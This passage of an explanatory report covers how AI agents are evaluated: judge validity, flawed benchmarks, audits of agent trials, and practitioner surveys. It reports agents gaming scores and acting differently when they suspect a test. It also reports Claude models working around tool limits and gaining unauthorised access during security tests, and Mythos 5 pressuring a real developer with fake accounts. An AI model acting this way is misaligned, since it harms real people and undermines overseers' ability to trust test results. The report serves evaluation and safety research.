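The evidence for the satisfaction judge is weaker still, because τ-Voice has no human ratings of satisfaction. Microsoft instead compared the judge with a text judge that ran on a different model. On a scale of 1 to 5, the two gave the same score in 37.4% of calls and were within one point of each other in 84.0%. Their rank correlation was 0.74, so they tend to rank calls similarly, but both could differ from what customers think.

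Comparisons of AI and human judges of voice agents suggest that a company has to validate each measure separately. In their survey, Negi and colleagues cite a study by Purwar and colleagues in which an AI judge's reliability depended on what it measured and how the researchers had configured it. The survey also covers work on acoustic shortcuts, where a judge responds to a feature of the sound instead of the quality it is supposed to assess. A confident, pleasant voice could plausibly have the same effect on an audio judge that words like "successfully" had on the judges of text.

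A company could use its own calls to test whether hearing the recording improves a judge's verdicts. It would give one judge the same calls twice, with and without the recording, and compare both sets of verdicts with those of people who had listened. The sample should include calls in which the agent misheard a code or obeyed a bystander, since a recording ought to help most with those.

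## Audits, incidents and surveys of practitioners

In the experiments and comparisons so far, researchers set the questions in advance. Developers have also learned about agent tests from audits that found broken benchmarks, incidents in which an agent did something during a test that nobody had planned for, and surveys of how companies work. This evidence is often closer to everyday practice, but it rarely shows how common a problem is or what caused it.

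### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

Claude Opus 4.5 failed the booking task because it found a loophole that served the customer better, and this is one of several cases where the test was at fault. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the same model first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some results depended on chance, so no agent could have reproduced them exactly. The model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed these faults and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes.

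In a benchmark from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, the instructions for some tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a good script can fail if the task doesn't specify where to save it and the grader checks only one location.

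Faults like these matter more as agents improve. Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible to pass. An agent that can pass 60% of the other tasks scores 54%, and about 22% of its failures are on impossible tasks. An agent that can pass 98% of the other tasks scores about 88%, but about 85% of its failures are on impossible tasks, so a developer who tries to fix those failures will mostly waste time.

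Anthropic suggests checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a trial and that each task has a reference solution that passes every grader. It says that if a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model. Anthropic also doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, because a score alone can't show whether the failures were fair.

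The opposite fault, passing bad work, is harder to notice because people rarely complain about a good score. Zhu and colleagues (not the group behind *RealUserSim*) published a checklist in 2025 that covers both faults. Its criteria include task validity, meaning roughly that an agent can pass only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass reflects real success. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhu's group inspected benchmarks by hand and found that the benchmarks overestimated performance by up to 100%. In Wang and colleagues' own audit at Berkeley, an AI system found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks. Repairing four of the benchmarks cut the share of tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work from nearly 100% to under 10%.

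A company can't use the Berkeley audit to determine how far a published score is wrong, because a flaw can exist without any agent having exploited it. Determining that requires reading the records of the trials.

### AI reviewers that read every trial

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 trials. The models typically used hundreds of millions of tokens per task, so people could not have read everything.

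Programs and simulations scored the work, without any AI judge. AI reviewers then read every trial for signs that the agent had pursued the score without doing the intended work. People checked each finding against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader before it counted. The commands had to show what the agent was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning could support a finding, but Cole and colleagues did not require it, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

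The researchers counted 38 trials (1.3%), with rates for individual models ranging from zero to 5.3%. Eight of the 38 had earned some credit. Removing that credit lowered models' averages by at most 0.13 points and did not change their ranking. The researchers did not count another 11 borderline cases, but published them so readers can judge them for themselves.

This division of labour seems sensible, because people can remove the AI reviewers' false alarms afterwards. But hand checks of the findings can't reveal attempts that the reviewers missed, and Cole and colleagues caution that finding none doesn't prove there were none. If people read 300 random unflagged trials and found no attempts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged trials contain one. That could still mean nearly 30 missed cases, compared with the 38 found.

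### Agents that suspect a test

An audit can establish that the tasks and graders are sound, but the score may still be misleading if the agent behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of trials in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

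A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, and Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An AI investigator examines readings of the model's internal state, and an AI judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, either in direction or in size.

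The objection is a good one, because the frequency of suspicion doesn't by itself tell us how misleading a test is. Suppose an agent breaks the policy at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Let q be the share of conversations in which it suspects one. If nothing else differs between the test and real service,

$$\text{rate in use}-\text{rate in test}=(q_{\text{test}}-q_{\text{use}})(b-a).$$

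The test is accurate if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (b = a), or if it is just as suspicious of real customers.

Some early evidence suggests that both can happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that offers an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%).

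If an agent with those two rates suspected 96% of tests and no real conversations, its rate would be about 8% in the test and 34% in real use. This is only an illustration, because it combines figures for two models on different tasks. peralice also describes the result as tentative, and deliberately chose the wording change most likely to have an effect. The added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But the model may also sometimes have suspected a test without being told, in which case 34% is too low for an unsuspecting model.

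None of this evidence comes from customer service. An agent could recognize an airline test from an unusually polite customer or a booking system whose clock has stopped in May 2024. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. It is unknown whether an agent that recognized the test would handle refunds differently. A test that looks artificial isn't necessarily a bad one, since Kissane and colleagues made coding audits much more realistic without significantly changing how often the models misbehaved.

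### Harm done by the test itself

A question about cancellation policy can't cancel anybody's flight. An agent under test can, if its tools reach real systems.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a website had restricted or charged for, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

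Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment of the impact.

A state check on the test's own database would have missed the form, which went to somebody else's website.

Anthropic regards these actions as much less serious than four earlier incidents, which it examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security test. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error by the people running the test had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

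The search for these incidents was also a test of AI reviewers. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

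The first search failed because the reviewer never received the right transcripts, so better judgment would not have helped. The wider search is more convincing, and finding all four known incidents is a useful check. But with only four incidents, a reviewer that misses half of all such incidents would still find all of them about 6% of the time.

AISI's own tests also caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 trials, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these trials, in which the model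 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the exercise. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

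In peralice's experiment, a model behaved better when told that it was in a test, but here a model behaved worse after deciding that its victims were imaginary. So b − a in the formula above can be positive or negative, and a company can't correct a test score by assuming that agents always behave better in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides a person isn't real could make the same mistake when deployed.

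Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

AISI paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring trials as they run, and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It then resumed most of its testing.

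Most of these incidents involved models with their safeguards removed, working on hacking exercises, so their frequency is very weak evidence of how an agent that handles refunds would behave. The precautions are easier to apply to such an agent. An airline can test its agent on a copy of the booking system that can't send emails, charge cards or reach partner airlines, and check that the isolation works before the agent starts.

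### Failures in service

Incidents with deployed systems are useful because they involve real customers, and some of the best-documented ones have reached a court or tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

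The chatbot changed no booking, so a state check would have found nothing wrong. A single static question about the bereavement policy might well have caught the error. Testers therefore need to check what an agent tells customers as well as the outcomes of its actions. However, the case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used older technology.

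The BBC reported in June 2024 that McDonald's was removing an automated voice-ordering system, built with IBM, from more than 100 American drive-through restaurants. Customers had posted videos of it getting their orders wrong. The videos show that such errors happened but not how often, because people rarely post videos of correct orders. Both systems are also much older than the voice agents that now lead Sierra's leaderboard.

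Companies have little reason to publish failures that would otherwise stay private. A company can use known incidents to write test cases, but a lack of reports about a product is not evidence that it works.

### How companies test the agents they deploy

Surveys of practitioners give a wider view but rely on self-reports. From April to November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). They kept the 86 responses about deployed systems, including pilots.

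Respondents to the survey could select more than one method their teams use to evaluate agents. Human checks were the most common at 74%, followed by AI judges at 52% and rule-based checks at 42%.

Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, so the percentages correspond to 23, 16 and 13 systems. With so few answers, the 95% interval for human checks runs from about 57% to 86%, and the gap between AI judges and rules is three systems. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question allowed several answers, so the responses can't show which method each system relied on most.

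"Human checks" covers both testing, where experts grade answers during development, and daily use, where employees approve each of the agent's suggestions. In one interviewed team, for example, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. An airline whose agent cancels bookings without an employee's approval lacks this protection, so it needs better evidence before launch.

Most teams with an AI judge also used human reviewers. In the survey, 39% of systems used both, which works out at 12 of the 16 that had an AI judge. All the interviewed teams with an AI judge also had people review some of the output. The judge gave each response a confidence score and sent the doubtful ones to experts. The team also drew a random sample from the responses the judge was confident about.

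The random sample is important because AI judges are often confident about the failures that matter most, such as a forbidden cancellation that the customer asked for. A team that reviewed only the cases the judge was unsure about would miss these failures. The survey doesn't show how large the samples were or how many errors they revealed.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on customer feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly divide users between two versions of a system. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in regulated fields said they had no public data to work with, and two of them spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team adapts its agent to each client, with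 different tools and local dialogue, and said this made a standard benchmark impractical.

Some teams made up for weak tests by limiting what the agent could do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could read records but not change them. Others worked in an isolated copy where programs checked each change before it took effect. These limits reduce the harm from an undetected error and leave fewer steps over which errors can compound.

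The study can't show that these methods work, because it covers systems that reached deployment. Without comparable data on the agents that companies abandoned, we can't tell whether the successful teams tested differently. Respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and from events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Agents have improved a great deal since November 2025, so companies may now allow them more freedom. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

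*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that collecting evaluation results is often easier than using them. It is based on interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with 19 people who build products on language models in fields including healthcare, law and education. Most worked with existing models and had no team dedicated to evaluation. Their methods ranged from "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and forms an impression, to organised company-wide processes.

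The gap in the title is between knowing that a product fails and knowing what to change. Participants had evaluation data but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval system, or the model. For instance, if an airline's agent cancels a ticket it shouldn't, the policy may be missing from its instructions, a search may have returned the wrong section, or the model may have misread the right one. Each cause needs a different fix, and a pass rate of 60% doesn't distinguish between them.

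Better records, such as transcripts that include the policy text the agent received, would let a reviewer rule out some of the causes immediately. The developer could then change one part and rerun the same tasks several times, as some of the harness experiments did.

Van der Maden's group argues that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. This argument is reasonable for qualities such as humour or tone, where a team may not know what it wants until it sees examples. It is much weaker for a rule such as the 24-hour limit on cancellations, which a program can check. Nineteen interviews can identify a problem but can't show how common it is, and many participants worked on summaries or question answering, not on agents.

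A larger study inside Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which van der Maden's group cites, provides some support. It combined 26 interviews with 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' testing effort, and only 36.3% had what the researchers considered proper evaluation mechanisms.

### From test scores to results in use

A company would most like to know whether agents that score higher before release also serve customers better afterwards, but there seems to be little public evidence on this. None of the benchmark studies discussed so far tracked the same agents after release and compared the two results. Such data are probably scarce because most of the teams interviewed had no benchmark score to compare, and companies usually keep their deployment data private.

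*OWE-Bench* offers a partial substitute. Its agents could test their work on some cases while developing it, and the researchers then scored the finished work on hidden cases by the same rule. On the 21 tasks with both scores, models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated by 21 points.

For most models the drop was between 10 and 22 points, but for Gemini 4 Argon it was 35. Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if judged only on the cases it could see. The visible scores were still informative, since an agent that made eight attempts and submitted the one with the best visible score kept about half of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

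A company that adjusts its agent until it passes a fixed set of test conversations risks a similar drop when new customers arrive. The size of that drop is hard to estimate from *OWE-Bench* because some of its hidden cases differ from the visible ones by design, the researchers selected tasks that agents found difficult, and every case is simulated.

A test's time limit can also change which model scores higher. With one eighth of the usual limit, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 22.1%. With the full limit, Fable scored 54.6% and Astra 44.2%. A company whose customers expect an answer within seconds could choose the wrong model if it relied on a score from a test that allowed hours.

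A test can also hide an improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and missed its gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new test for agents, which gave a clearer picture. This is a vendor's account of its own model, but it fits the evidence that static scores and agent scores can diverge.

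Anthropic compares the main ways to learn how an agent performs, before and after release:

| Method | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Whether a change broke something, across thousands of tasks and with no risk to customers | Create false confidence if the tasks don't resemble real use |
| Monitoring live conversations | What customers really ask, and failures that the tests missed | No answer key; problems reach customers first |
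| A/B tests | The effect of a change on real outcomes, such as completed requests | Take days or weeks; seldom explain the cause |
| Customer feedback | Problems that nobody expected | Few customers respond, mostly about severe problems |
| Reading transcripts | Subtle faults, and whether the graders are fair | Slow, with uneven coverage |
| Systematic grading by people | The best standard for calibrating AI judges | Expensive; graders disagree |

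An A/B test comes closest to providing the missing evidence because it randomly assigns real customers to each version and measures the results. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 60% to 65%, a company would need about 1,500 conversations with each version and a reliable verdict on each conversation. If an AI judge supplies the verdicts, its errors shrink the measured difference, so the company needs even more conversations.
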